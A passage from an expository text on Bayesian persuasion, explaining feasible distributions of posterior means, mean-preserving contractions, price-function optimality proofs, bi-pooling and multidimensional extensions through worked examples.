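$$\sum_a q(a,\omega) = p(\omega) \;\text{ for every } \omega, \qquad \sum_\omega q(a,\omega)\,[u(a,\omega) - u(a',\omega)] \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } a, a'.$$

The first set is Bayes plausibility in another form, and the second ensures that the receiver has no reason to disobey. Everything is linear in $q$, so this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. With ten states and five actions, it has only 50 unknowns. In the courtroom example, the problem is to choose how many guilty and innocent defendants to recommend for conviction, provided the innocent don't outnumber the guilty. The solution is again to recommend convicting 60 percent of all defendants, half of them guilty and half innocent. Arieli and colleagues note that the same approach, due to Bergemann and Morris among others, also works for several receivers with few actions.

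If the receiver can choose from a continuum of actions, such as a price or a quantity, this program has infinitely many unknowns. Dworczak and Kolotilin then work with the prices of the states. They look for a price $r(\omega)$ for each state so that

$$\hat v(\mu) \le \sum_\omega r(\omega)\,\mu(\omega) \quad \text{for every belief } \mu,$$

and make the total cost of the prior, $\sum_\omega r(\omega)\,p(\omega)$, as small as possible. Any prices that satisfy the inequality give an upper limit on what the sender can achieve, just as the line $2x$ did for the prosecutor. If a proposed information structure reaches that limit, it is optimal. With finitely many states that all have positive prior probability, the lowest limit always equals the sender's best payoff. The search is now over $n$ prices instead of $n$ whole beliefs, but the inequality must still hold at every belief, and in practice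 one often has to guess the solution before one can verify it.

Economists have made the most progress on problems where payoffs depend on less than the full belief. If the receiver's action and the sender's payoff depend only on the posterior mean, the sender's payoff can again be drawn as a curve, however many states there are. But a distribution of posterior means can average to the prior mean and still not be feasible.

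## Which distributions of posterior means can be produced

Many decisions depend only on the expected value of the state. Suppose a buyer can buy a product of unknown quality $y$ at a price $c$, for a gain of $y - c$. The expected gain is the expected quality minus the price, so the buyer buys whenever the posterior mean is above $c$. A buyer who is sure that quality is 1/2 therefore acts the same way as one who thinks it is 0 or 1 with equal chances.

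Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, treats this threshold decision as equivalent to one in which the receiver picks a number and loses the squared distance between it and the state. The receiver's best choice is then the posterior mean, as in the lobbying example. More generally, only the mean matters when the payoff from each action is linear in the state. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, describe this as risk neutrality about the state. They also point out that if payoffs depend on a different single average, one can redefine the state so that this average is its mean. For example, if payoffs depend on the expected value of $y^2$, one can redefine the state as $y^2$. This does not work if payoffs depend on two averages, such as those of $y$ and $y^2$.

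A receiver of this kind can learn a great deal without changing what they do. In Kolotilin's example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the sender reveals its size but not its sign. The posterior mean is 0 after every message, so the receiver acts as they would if the sender had revealed nothing. The distribution of the posterior mean is enough to predict the receiver's behaviour.

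### A uniform state

Suppose the state is uniform on $[0,1]$, so the prior mean is 1/2. Posterior means of 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, have the right average, but no information structure can produce them. As in the example with states −1, 0 and 1, a posterior mean at either extreme requires certainty that the state is at that extreme, and here the state is exactly 0 or 1 with probability zero.

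To see how far apart the means can be, take a message that the sender sends with overall probability $q$, and let $a$ be the posterior mean after it. Write $h(y)$ for the probability of the message in state $y$. Then $\int_0^1 h(y)\,dy = q$ and $\int_0^1 y\,h(y)\,dy = qa$. The sender makes $a$ as low as possible by sending the message in all the states from 0 to $q$ and in no others, which gives a mean of $q/2$. No other rule can do better, because

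$$qa - q^2 = \int_0^1 (y-q)\,h(y)\,dy \;\ge\; \int_0^q (y-q)\,dy = -\frac{q^2}{2}.$$

The inequality holds because $y-q$ is negative below $q$, where $h$ is at most 1, and positive above $q$, where $h$ is at least 0. Rearranging gives $a \ge q/2$.

With two equally likely messages, the lower mean must therefore be at least 1/4. Since the two means average 1/2, the higher one can be at most 3/4. The sender gets means of 1/4 and 3/4 by reporting whether the state is below 1/2, so this is the widest equal-weight pair. The sender can produce narrower pairs by adding noise. For example, if the sender names the correct half of the interval 70 percent of the time and the wrong half otherwise, the means are 0.4 and 0.6.

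With more than two messages, the messages must be checked in combination as well as separately. Suppose the planned means are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.75, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.5, and each of the two low means passes the separate check because it is at least half its own probability. But the plan is impossible, because the two low messages together have probability 0.4 and an average of 0.125, while the lowest 40 percent of states average 0.2. The first message would use all the states below 0.2, and the second would need some of them too.

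### The theorem and two tests

Recall that the feasible distributions of posterior means are exactly the *mean-preserving contractions* of the prior. An example from Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions*, shows what this involves. The state is 0, 1/2 or 1, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A contraction divides each state's probability among several piles and then moves each pile to its own average:

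| | Pile 1 | Pile 2 | Pile 3 | Pile 4 | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| State 1/2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| State 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Average state | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 0.55 |

The last two rows give the contracted distribution, whose mean is still 0.55 but whose values are closer together than 0 and 1. The table also describes an information structure in which each pile is a message. In state 0, for example, the sender sends message 1 with probability 2/3 and message 2 with probability 1/3. The mathematicians Elton and Hill call this kind of pooling "fusion". For distributions with infinitely many values, their definition also includes the limits of these poolings.

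It would be tedious to search for suitable piles every time, but two tests make this unnecessary. Let the state lie between 0 and 1. Write $G(x)$ for the prior probability that the state is at most $x$, and $F(x)$ for the probability that the posterior mean is at most $x$. Then $F$ is a mean-preserving contraction of $G$ if and only if

$$\int \varphi\,dF \le \int \varphi\,dG \quad \text{for every convex function } \varphi,$$

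where each integral is the expected value of $\varphi$ under that distribution. If this holds, $F$ is below $G$ in the *convex order*. An equivalent condition is

$$\int_0^x F(t)\,dt \le \int_0^x G(t)\,dt \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } [0,1], \text{ with equality at } x=1.$$

The integrals in the second test are also expected values. For a random quantity $X$ with distribution $F$, the integral of $F$ up to $x$ equals $E[\max(x-X,0)]$, the average amount by which $X$ falls short of $x$. At $x=1$ this is one minus the mean, so the equality there requires the two means to match. As a function of $y$, $\max(x-y,0)$ slopes down until $y$ reaches $x$ and is flat afterwards. It is convex, so any distribution that passes the convex-function test passes the integral test. Conversely, one can approximate any convex function on the interval by adding positive multiples of these bent lines to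 a straight line. The straight line has the same expected value under both distributions because their means are equal, and the inequalities order the expected values of the bent lines, so any distribution that passes the integral test also passes the convex-function test.

For the uniform state, $\int_0^x G = x^2/2$. Means of 0 and 1 with equal probability give $\int_0^x F = x/2$, which is too large everywhere strictly between 0 and 1. For means of 1/4 and 3/4, the integral between those two points is $(x-1/4)/2$, and

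$$\frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x - 1/4}{2} = \frac{(x-1/2)^2}{2} \ge 0.$$

The two sides are equal at $x = 1/2$, so any wider equal-weight pair would fail there.

If the prior has finitely many states, it is enough to compare the integrals at those states. Between neighbouring states the integral of $G$ is a straight line and the integral of $F$ is convex, so if the integral of $F$ is above the line anywhere between them, it is also above it at one of the two states. In the opening example with states −1, 0 and 1, the average shortfall at 0 is 1/2 for the proposed posterior means and only 1/3 for the prior, so no information can produce the proposed distribution.

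The convex-function test also works when the state is a list of several numbers, such as a product's quality and its durability. But Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, notes that the integral test has no direct counterpart in that case. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) collects results that help explain why. In one dimension, all convex functions can be built from functions with a single bend. In two or more dimensions, every convex function has functions arbitrarily close to it that cannot be built from others, so there is no short list to check.

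### Why the theorem holds

The condition is necessary because of Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Let $Y$ be the state and $X = E[Y \mid s]$ the posterior mean after signal $s$. For any convex $\varphi$,

$$E[\varphi(X)] = E\big[\varphi(E[Y \mid s])\big] \le E\big[E[\varphi(Y) \mid s]\big] = E[\varphi(Y)].$$

The last step is the law of iterated expectations. Since $X$ has distribution $F$ and $Y$ has distribution $G$, this is the convex-function test.

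Taking $\varphi(y) = y^2$ shows that the posterior mean never has a larger variance than the state. But a distribution can have the right mean and a small enough variance and still be infeasible. Suppose the state is uniform on $[0, 1]$, and consider a posterior mean that is 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 with probability 0.9. Its average is 1/2, as required, and its variance is 1/36, compared with 1/12 for the state. However, a posterior mean of 0 requires the receiver to be certain that the state is 0, and this cannot happen with probability 0.1 because the state equals 0 with probability zero.

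For the converse, we need to find an information structure for any $F$ that passes the test. Suppose first that the posterior mean takes finitely many values $x$ with probabilities $f(x)$, and the state takes finitely many values $y$ with positive probabilities $g(y)$. We look for joint probabilities $p(x,y) \ge 0$ that satisfy

$$\sum_y p(x,y) = f(x), \qquad \sum_x p(x,y) = g(y), \qquad \sum_y p(x,y)\,(y-x) = 0.$$

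The first two conditions fix the separate distributions of $x$ and $y$. The third requires the average state that goes with $x$ to equal $x$. A joint distribution with these properties is a *martingale coupling* of $F$ and $G$. Once we have one, we can define

$$\pi(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{g(y)}$$

and have the sender report $x$ with this probability when the state is $y$. A receiver who hears $x$ then has a posterior mean of $x$, and hears it with probability $f(x)$.

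The remaining question is whether a coupling always exists. The conditions are linear equations in non-negative unknowns. By Farkas's lemma, a basic result in linear programming, if they have no solution then there are numbers $\alpha(x)$, $\beta(y)$ and $\gamma(x)$ with

$$\alpha(x) + \beta(y) + \gamma(x)(y-x) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } x, y, \qquad \sum_x f(x)\alpha(x) + \sum_y g(y)\beta(y) > 0.$$

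Let $\varphi(y)$ be the largest value of $\alpha(x) + \gamma(x)(y-x)$ over all $x$. This function is the highest of finitely many straight lines, so it is convex. It is at least $\alpha(x)$ at each posterior mean $x$, and at most $-\beta(y)$ at each state $y$. Therefore

$$\sum_x f(x)\varphi(x) \ge \sum_x f(x)\alpha(x) > -\sum_y g(y)\beta(y) \ge \sum_y g(y)\varphi(y),$$

and $F$ fails the convex-function test for this $\varphi$. So if $F$ passes the test for every convex function, a coupling exists.

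Kolotilin explains the theorem in terms of garbling. A sender who reveals the state produces the prior as the distribution of posterior means. Every other policy garbles that information, and the sender can choose any garbling that pools states at their averages.

If the sender's best test is imperfect, its result can again take the place of the state. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), the feasible distributions are then the mean-preserving contractions of the distribution of posterior means that the best test produces. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] but the best test shows only which third of the interval contains it. The test then produces three equally likely posterior means, 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. To produce two equally likely means as far apart as possible, the sender reports "low" for the bottom third and "high" for the top third, and tosses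 a coin to choose between the two reports for the middle third. The resulting means are 5/18 and 13/18, slightly closer together than the 1/4 and 3/4 that a perfect test would allow.

### Why this is not Strassen's theorem

Economists sometimes attribute this result to Volker Strassen, who proved a closely related theorem in 1965. Sinander, in a note dated November 2026, argues that the two are different. Strassen proved that a distribution $F$ is a mean-preserving contraction of a distribution $G$ exactly when there are *some* random quantities $X$ and $Y$, with distributions $F$ and $G$ respectively, such that $E[Y \mid X] = X$. In a persuasion problem, the state $Y$ is given, and the sender can choose only the signal.

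Suppose the state is the roll of a particular fair die. Strassen's theorem guarantees a message with the right relationship to some random number that has the same distribution. That number might be the roll of a different die, and a message about it would not help anyone predict the first. As Sinander puts it, using the theorem directly means choosing the state as well as the signal, which makes no economic sense.

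Strassen's theorem supplies a pair $(X', Y')$ with the right joint distribution, but we still need to construct $X$ from the actual state $Y$. When $Y = y$, we draw $X$ with the probabilities that $X'$ has when $Y' = y$. Because $Y$ and $Y'$ have the same distribution, $(X,Y)$ has the same joint distribution as $(X',Y')$, so $E[Y \mid X] = X$. The general result that justifies this step is the *transfer theorem* in the probabilist Olav Kallenberg's textbook. In the proof above, the formula for $\pi(x \mid y)$ gives the probabilities for drawing $X$.

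This step requires a source of randomness that is independent of the state. Sinander calls a probability space "rich" if it contains one, and remarks that economists usually take this for granted. Without such a source, a prosecutor's report could depend only on whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor could reveal guilt or conceal it, but could not recommend convicting three of every seven innocent defendants.

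With that source of randomness, the feasible distributions depend on the state only through its distribution. Two different dice with the same odds allow the same distributions of posterior means, because the sender can apply the same rule to either. Sinander notes that this was not obvious in advance. This is why the usual shorthand, "a state with distribution $G$", is harmless. The result for a given state immediately implies Strassen's theorem, but deriving the hard direction of that result from Strassen's theorem requires the extra step.

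The argument changes no conclusion about persuasion, but it does affect who should get credit for the result, and economists disagree about that. Sinander is unsure whom to credit, but finds versions of the result in a 1929 paper by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya and in Blackwell's 1951 paper, and a statement without a complete proof in a 2014 working paper by Kolotilin. *Persuaded Search* (2023) credits Blackwell's 1953 work and a 1970 paper by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) credits only Blackwell, and *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) credits Rothschild and Stiglitz along with more recent work by Gentzkow and Kamenica. Wang's paper, dated a week after Sinander's note, still traces the result to Strassen and Blackwell together. That is defensible if Blackwell's experiments, which are information structures, supply the missing step, but Wang does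 not explain this.

### Curves between two bounds

The integral test has a simple picture, which Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) used in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*. Following Rothschild and Stiglitz, they represent each distribution $F$ by the curve

$$I_F(x) = \int_0^x F(t)\,dt.$$

The slope of this curve at $x$ is $F(x)$, the probability that the posterior mean is at most $x$. This probability never falls as $x$ increases, so the curve is convex. If the posterior mean takes some value with positive probability, the curve has a kink at that value, where its slope increases by that probability.

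Full disclosure gives the highest feasible curve, $I_G$. Disclosing nothing gives the lowest, which is flat up to the prior mean $m$ and then rises with slope 1. A distribution of posterior means is feasible exactly when its curve lies between these bounds, and every convex curve between them represents such a distribution. The bounds meet at 0 and at 1, so any convex curve between them has a slope between 0 and 1 and represents a distribution with mean $m$.

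For the uniform state, the curves have these heights:

| | $x = 1/4$ | $x = 1/2$ | $x = 3/4$ | $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Means 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Full disclosure | 1/32 | 1/8 | 9/32 | 1/2 |
| Means 0 and 1 (infeasible) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The curve for means of 1/4 and 3/4 touches the upper bound at 1/2, where the sender divides the interval. Whenever the sender divides the interval and reports which part contains the state, the curve touches the bound at each dividing point. At every $x$, the curve equals the highest of the tangents to $x^2/2$ at 0, at each dividing point and at 1, and its kinks are at the posterior means. Dividing the interval into thirds, for instance, puts kinks at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

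The picture also shows why the right average is enough when the state is either 0 or 1. With a prior probability $p$ of state 1, the upper bound is the straight line $(1-p)x$. Any convex curve that starts and ends on a straight line stays on or below it in between, so the upper bound rules nothing out. The convex-function test gives the same answer. A convex function on $[0,1]$ satisfies $\varphi(x) \le (1-x)\varphi(0) + x\varphi(1)$, and averaging over any $F$ with mean $p$ gives

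$$\int \varphi\,dF \le (1-p)\,\varphi(0) + p\,\varphi(1) = \int \varphi\,dG.$$

Every distribution on $[0,1]$ with mean $p$ is therefore feasible, consistent with the splitting lemma. If the prior also gives some probability to states strictly between 0 and 1, the upper bound falls below the straight line and the feasible set shrinks. The distribution that puts all the probability on 0 and 1 is the first to become infeasible.

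The height of a curve above the curve for silence measures what the information is worth to a particular receiver. The buyer who faces a price $c$, and buys if the posterior mean is higher, has an expected gain of $E[\max(X-c,0)]$ with information and $\max(m-c,0)$ without it. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, shows that the difference equals the gap at $c$ between the curve for $F$ and the curve for silence. If the state is uniform and the sender reports only whether it is below 1/2, a buyer facing a price of 1/2 gains 1/8, as much as from full disclosure. A buyer facing a price of 1/4 gains nothing, because neither message gives a posterior mean below the price, whereas full disclosure would be worth 1/32. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in the *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"*, use a version of the curve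 whose height at $c$ is the buyer's whole expected gain, $E[\max(X-c,0)]$. Silence and full disclosure again give its bounds.

If one curve is nowhere below another, every such buyer weakly prefers the information that the first curve represents. Curello and Sinander use this as their definition of more informative, and note that it is less demanding than Blackwell's, which requires every possible decision maker to agree. For example, revealing the size of a state but not its sign would help someone who bets on the size, but it produces the same curve as revealing nothing.

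Curves can also cross. Suppose the state is uniform and the sender reports whether it is below 1/4 instead of 1/2. The gain rises from 0 to 1/32 for a buyer who faces a price of 1/4, but falls from 1/8 to 3/32 for a buyer who faces a price of 1/2.

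## The best distribution of posterior means for a sender

When only the posterior mean matters, let $\hat v(x)$ be the sender's expected payoff at posterior mean $x$. The sender chooses the feasible distribution $F$ that maximizes the average of $\hat v$. For a binary state, every distribution whose average is the prior mean is feasible, so the sender's best payoff is the concave closure of $\hat v$ at the prior mean. With more states, the distributions that reach this value may not be mean-preserving contractions of the prior, in which case the value is only an upper bound on the sender's payoff.

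Suppose the quality of a seller's product is uniform on $[0,1]$. The price is 3/4, and the buyer buys if the posterior mean is at least 3/4. The seller receives 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. The concave closure of this payoff is $4x/3$ for posterior means $x$ up to 3/4, so it equals 2/3 at the prior mean of 1/2. To sell with probability 2/3, the seller would have to give the buyer a posterior mean of 3/4 with probability 2/3 and of 0 with probability 1/3. The seller could do this if quality were either 0 or 1 with equal probability, but when quality is uniform, a posterior mean of 0 has probability zero.

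If the seller stays silent, the buyer never buys. Under full disclosure, the buyer buys with probability 1/4. The seller does better by revealing only whether quality is at least 1/2. A favourable report then gives a posterior mean of exactly 3/4, and the buyer buys with probability 1/2.

### Proving a policy optimal with prices

To show that no policy sells more than half the time, take the function $r(x) = \max(0, 4x-2)$. It is convex, and it is never below the seller's payoff, since it is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 from 3/4 upwards. Let $Y$ be the quality and $X$ the posterior mean under any policy. Then

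$$E[\hat v(X)] \le E[r(X)] \le E[r(Y)] = \int_{1/2}^1 (4y-2)\,dy = \frac12.$$

The first inequality holds because $r$ is on or above $\hat v$, and the second is the convex-function test for a contraction.

In the courtroom example, the line $2x$ gave the upper limit in the same way. A straight line also gives an upper limit here, but the smallest it can give is 2/3, from $4x/3$. A convex function can bend to fit the payoff more closely, so it gives a smaller upper limit.

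We can find $r$ by working backwards from the policy. If the policy reaches the limit, both inequalities must be equalities. For the first, $r$ must equal the payoff at every posterior mean the policy produces. For the second, $r$ must be straight across each group of states the policy pools, because otherwise pooling would lower the average of $r$. If the seller reveals every quality below 1/2 and pools the rest, then $r$ must be 0 below 1/2, equal 1 at 3/4, and be straight from 1/2 to 1, so it is $4x-2$ on the upper half. Since $r$ is also straight on the lower half, pooling the low qualities is equally good.

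Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, developed this argument into a general method. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, restate the result as follows. A feasible distribution $F$ is optimal if there is a *price function* $r$ that

- is convex,
- is on or above $\hat v$ everywhere,
- equals $\hat v$ at every posterior mean that $F$ produces, and
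- has the same expectation under $F$ as under the prior.

Conversely, some optimal distribution has a price function if $\hat v$ is bounded, takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and has a bounded slope near each end of the interval. The seller's payoff satisfies these conditions, even though it jumps at 3/4.

The name comes from an economic analogy. Dworczak and Martini picture the sender as a consumer who owns the prior and uses it to buy posterior beliefs from a firm that can garble the state. Dworczak and Kolotilin compare the sender to a producer, whose stock of items a wholesaler offers to buy. An item of quality 1 has a price of 2 for the same reason a guilty defendant did, because it lets the seller sell an item of quality 1/2 as well. Prices must be convex because the buyer responds only to average quality. An item of quality 0.6 and one of quality 1, grouped together, sell as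 well as two items of quality 0.8. If the wholesaler paid more for the two items of quality 0.8, the seller could group the other pair and ask for the higher price.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Dworczak and Kolotilin derive these prices from the prices of states in the general persuasion problem. The price of a posterior mean is the lowest average price of any mixture of states with that mean. If the only states are 0 and 1, just one mixture has mean $x$, so the price is a straight line in $x$ and the lowest limit is the concave closure. With intermediate states, other mixtures may have a lower average price, so the price can curve below the line.

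This construction also extends the method to states that are lists of numbers. The published version proves that a price function exists in any number of dimensions if the slope of $\hat v$ is bounded everywhere. This condition is stronger than the one-dimensional one, and the seller's payoff fails it because of the jump. But a price function that has already been found can still be used to check a policy, as long as the payoff is bounded and measurable.

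### Buyers who face different prices

Now suppose the price $c$ varies from buyer to buyer, with density $6c(1-c)$, so most prices are near 1/2. A buyer with posterior mean $x$ buys if the price is at most $x$, so the probability of a sale is $\hat v(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$. This payoff is *S-shaped*, meaning convex up to some point (here 1/2) and concave after it. Silence and full disclosure both give a sale with probability 1/2.

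A natural guess is that the seller should reveal low qualities, where the payoff is convex, and pool high ones. Let the pool start at $k$, so that its mean is $(1+k)/2$. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, for a smooth payoff, the price function over a pool is the tangent to the payoff at the pool's mean. Below $k$ the price function equals the payoff, so the tangent must meet the payoff curve at $k$. A tangent to this cubic at $m$ meets the curve again at $3/2 - 2m$. Setting this equal to $k$ gives

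$$k = \frac32 - (1+k), \qquad \text{so} \quad k = \frac14 \quad \text{and} \quad m = \frac58.$$

The policy is optimal because the function that equals $\hat v$ up to 1/4 and the tangent afterwards is convex and never below $\hat v$. The policy raises the probability of a sale to about 0.526. The concave closure gives 0.5625, which the seller cannot reach.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk proved in 2022 that every S-shaped payoff leads to a policy of this form, though the cutoff may be at one end of the interval. Arieli and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A tangent that stays above the payoff can touch it inside the interval only where the payoff is concave. An S-shaped payoff has one concave part, and a convex price function cannot touch that part with two different tangents, so there is at most one pool.

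Predicting how the best policy changes with the payoff is harder. Curello and Sinander study which changes in the payoff increase disclosure whatever the prior. They define a loose sense of "more convex" and prove that making the payoff more convex in this sense never leads the sender to choose strictly less informative signals. The new signal may still not be more informative than the old one, because the two signals' curves can cross. To rule that out, the payoff needs a further geometric property, which S-shaped payoffs have. Curello and Sinander find that no such conclusions hold for changes in the prior, except in trivial cases.

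### Two posterior means in one interval

The policies so far either reveal a state or pool an interval at its mean, but some payoffs require a more complicated policy. Arieli and colleagues give an example with a uniform state and a payoff that is 0 at posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3 and negative everywhere else. To get a payoff of 0, the sender must produce these two means with equal probability. A pool of the lowest states has a mean of 1/3 only if it runs from 0 to 2/3, but the remaining states then average 5/6. The sender therefore has to form the two pools from overlapping ranges of states.

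The same thing can happen with more ordinary payoffs. Suppose students' abilities are uniform on $[0,1]$. An employer offers a junior post at an expected ability of 1/2 or more and a senior post at 3/4 or more. The school values a senior post at 1 and a junior post at 1/2. If the school reveals or pools intervals, the students in senior posts are those above some ability $s$, and those in junior posts are between some $t$ and $s$. The first group must average at least 3/4, and the second at least 1/2, so $t + s \ge 1$. The school's payoff is then

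$$(1-s) + \frac{s-t}{2} = 1 - \frac{s+t}{2} \le \frac12,$$

which is no better than silence. The school can get 9/16 with the following rule:

| Ability | Probability of a junior recommendation | Probability of a senior recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 to 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Above 3/4 | 0 | 1 |

Each recommendation goes to 3/8 of all students. Those recommended for junior posts average 1/2, and those recommended for senior posts average 3/4, so the employer follows both recommendations.

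The price function $r(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1/2)$ shows that the rule is optimal. The function $r$ is never below the school's payoff, equals it at 1/2 and 3/4, and has an expectation of 9/16 under the prior. It is linear from 1/4 to 1 and meets the payoff at those two points, so the school spreads the students in that range over two posterior means.

Arieli and colleagues call this *bi-pooling*. Under a bi-pooling distribution, the sender reveals some states and divides the rest into separate intervals, each with one or two posterior means. They prove that, if the state has a continuous distribution with no gaps, the bi-pooling distributions are exactly the extreme points of the set of feasible distributions. By Bauer's principle, for any payoff that takes the higher value at its jumps, at least one bi-pooling distribution is optimal. Andreas Kleiner, Benny Moldovanu and Philipp Strack independently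 found the same extreme points.

The proof uses the curves $I_F$ and $I_G$ from the previous section. Suppose three posterior means lie between two neighbouring points where the curve for $F$ touches the upper bound. As with the laboratory's three reports, the sender could shift a little probability from the middle mean to the outer two, or from the outer two to the middle. Both changes are feasible if they are small enough, because the curve is strictly below the bound between those points. $F$ is halfway between the two resulting distributions, so it is not an extreme point.

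For the converse, suppose there are at most two means between neighbouring touching points, and $F$ is a mixture of two feasible distributions. Wherever the curve for $F$ touches the bound, the curves for the two feasible distributions touch it too, since neither can go above it. Because the prior is continuous, the bound has no kinks, so all three curves have the same slope at those points. The three distributions therefore assign the same probability to each interval and have the same average within it. The two feasible distributions put weight only on posterior means that $F$ uses, and with at most two means in an interval, the average determines the weights, so both distributions equal $F$.

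For a uniform state, an interval allows a pair of means exactly when they lie on either side of its midpoint and are at most half its length apart. In the school example, the interval from 1/4 to 1 has length 3/4, so the means can be up to 3/8 apart, and the school needs them to be only 1/4 apart.

The school's rule is random but *monotonic*, meaning that a more able student never has worse prospects. The school could avoid randomness by recommending students between 5/16 and 11/16 for junior posts, and everyone else above 1/4 for senior posts. This produces the same two means, but some of the weakest students in the range get the best recommendation. Arieli and colleagues prove that either kind of rule can produce any bi-pooling distribution. A monotonic rule without randomness can be optimal only if some optimal policy needs just one mean per pool. Arieli and colleagues also point out that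 non-monotonic rules can cause trouble in practice. For example, a bank might sue a rating agency that rates it below a bank with riskier assets, or take on risk to get a better rating.

No smaller class of distributions contains an optimum for every payoff, because each bi-pooling distribution is the only optimum for some continuous payoff. Arieli and colleagues construct such a payoff by taking a convex function that is linear over each pool and strictly convex elsewhere, then choosing a payoff that touches this function only at the posterior means in the distribution's support.

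The characterisation also narrows the search for a price function. In one of the paper's examples, the payoff has seven alternating convex and concave parts, and three straight lines touch it at two points each. Two of these lines touch it at points too far apart to support a pair of posterior means. The third line leads to a policy with two means for low states, one for intermediate states, and full disclosure for high states.

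If the prior has finitely many states, the sender may have to divide the probability of one state between neighbouring pools, and the result for intervals no longer applies as stated. Whitmeyer and Whitmeyer prove that, with $n$ states, an extreme point has at most $n$ posterior means. Their four-pile example from the previous section has only three states, so it is not extreme. It is a mixture of a distribution on 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with weight 4/7, and a distribution on 1/6, 1/2 and 3/4, with weight 3/7.

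### Cells instead of intervals

When the state is a list of numbers, Wang uses a result of the mathematicians Hadrien De March and Nizar Touzi, because we can no longer draw a curve and look for the points where it touches a bound. For each feasible distribution of posterior means, they divide the state space into convex *cells*. Any information structure that produces the distribution pools states only within a cell and its boundary. In one dimension, with a continuous prior, the cells are the intervals between touching points and the single points where the sender reveals the state. In a plane, they can be points, line segments or two-dimensional regions.

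Wang proves that, if the boundaries of the cells together have zero prior probability, a distribution is an extreme point exactly when the posterior means in almost every cell are affinely independent. A cell with $d$ dimensions can then contain at most $d+1$ means, which is one for a point, two for a line segment, and three for a region of the plane. Kleiner and colleagues had already shown that, if the prior has a density, extreme points with finitely many posterior means divide the state space in a similar way. Wang's theorem also covers infinitely many means and more general priors.

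The theorem partly answers a question that Dworczak and Kolotilin left open. They divide the state space into regions where the price function is affine, and show that some optimal policy produces no posterior mean that is an average of others from the same region. This leaves at most two means per region in one dimension but could leave infinitely many in two, since no point on a circle is an average of other points on it. They suggested that a finer division might reduce the number to $d+1$, and Wang's cells do this whenever the boundary condition holds.

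If the condition fails, affine independence is still necessary for an extreme point, but it is not sufficient. In Wang's example, the state is at the midpoint of each of the four sides of a square with probability 1/5, and is drawn uniformly from the square with the remaining probability 1/5. One possible distribution of posterior means puts probability 3/5 on the centre and 1/10 on each midpoint. Each mean is alone in its cell, so affine independence holds automatically. But the distribution is not an extreme point, because it is an equal mixture of two others, one with all its probability at the centre and one with 1/5 at each of the five points. The midpoints are on the boundary of the cell that contains the centre, so the sender can choose how much of their probability to reveal rather than pool.

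In one dimension, the boundary condition always holds if the prior has a density. In two dimensions, it also holds if the set of all boundary points is measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined area. In three or more dimensions, a density does not guarantee the condition for every division into convex cells. David Larman constructed a collection of disjoint line segments whose endpoints together have positive volume. It is an open question whether any persuasion problem leads to such cells.

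### Revealing a sum

A two-dimensional problem can require infinitely many cells. In another example from Wang, an online platform knows a product's value to a consumer and the commission it will earn from a sale. This pair of numbers is the state, and it is drawn uniformly from the unit square. The consumer has a private cost of buying, uniform on $[0,1]$, and buys if the expected value is at least the cost. If the posterior means of value and commission are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the platform sells with probability $x_1$ and expects to earn $x_1x_2$.

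Silence gives the platform $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Full disclosure gives the average product of two independent uniform numbers, which is also 1/4. To see how the platform can do better, write the payoff as

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

The first square is convex, so the platform gains by disclosing more about the sum of the two numbers. The second square enters with a minus sign, so disclosing which number is larger lowers the payoff. The platform can satisfy both aims at once by revealing the sum and nothing else. If the sum is $t$, symmetry makes both posterior means $t/2$. The expected payoff is

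$$\frac{E[(Y_1+Y_2)^2]}{4} = \frac14\left(\frac13 + \frac13 + \frac12\right) = \frac{7}{24},$$

or about 0.292. The price function $r(x_1,x_2) = (x_1+x_2)^2/4$ proves that this is the best possible. It is convex, is at least $x_1x_2$ everywhere, and has an expectation of 7/24 under the prior.

Each value of the sum corresponds to a line segment across the square. These segments are the cells, and the platform pools the states on each one at its midpoint. Each cell has a single posterior mean, but there are uncountably many cells, so the limit of $d+1$ means per cell doesn't limit the total number of means. Wang shows that every optimal policy produces this same distribution of posterior means. No policy with finitely many messages reaches 7/24, but revealing only whether the sum is above 1 gets fairly close. Both posterior means are then 2/3 or both are 1/3, with equal probability. This gives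 5/18, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain over silence.

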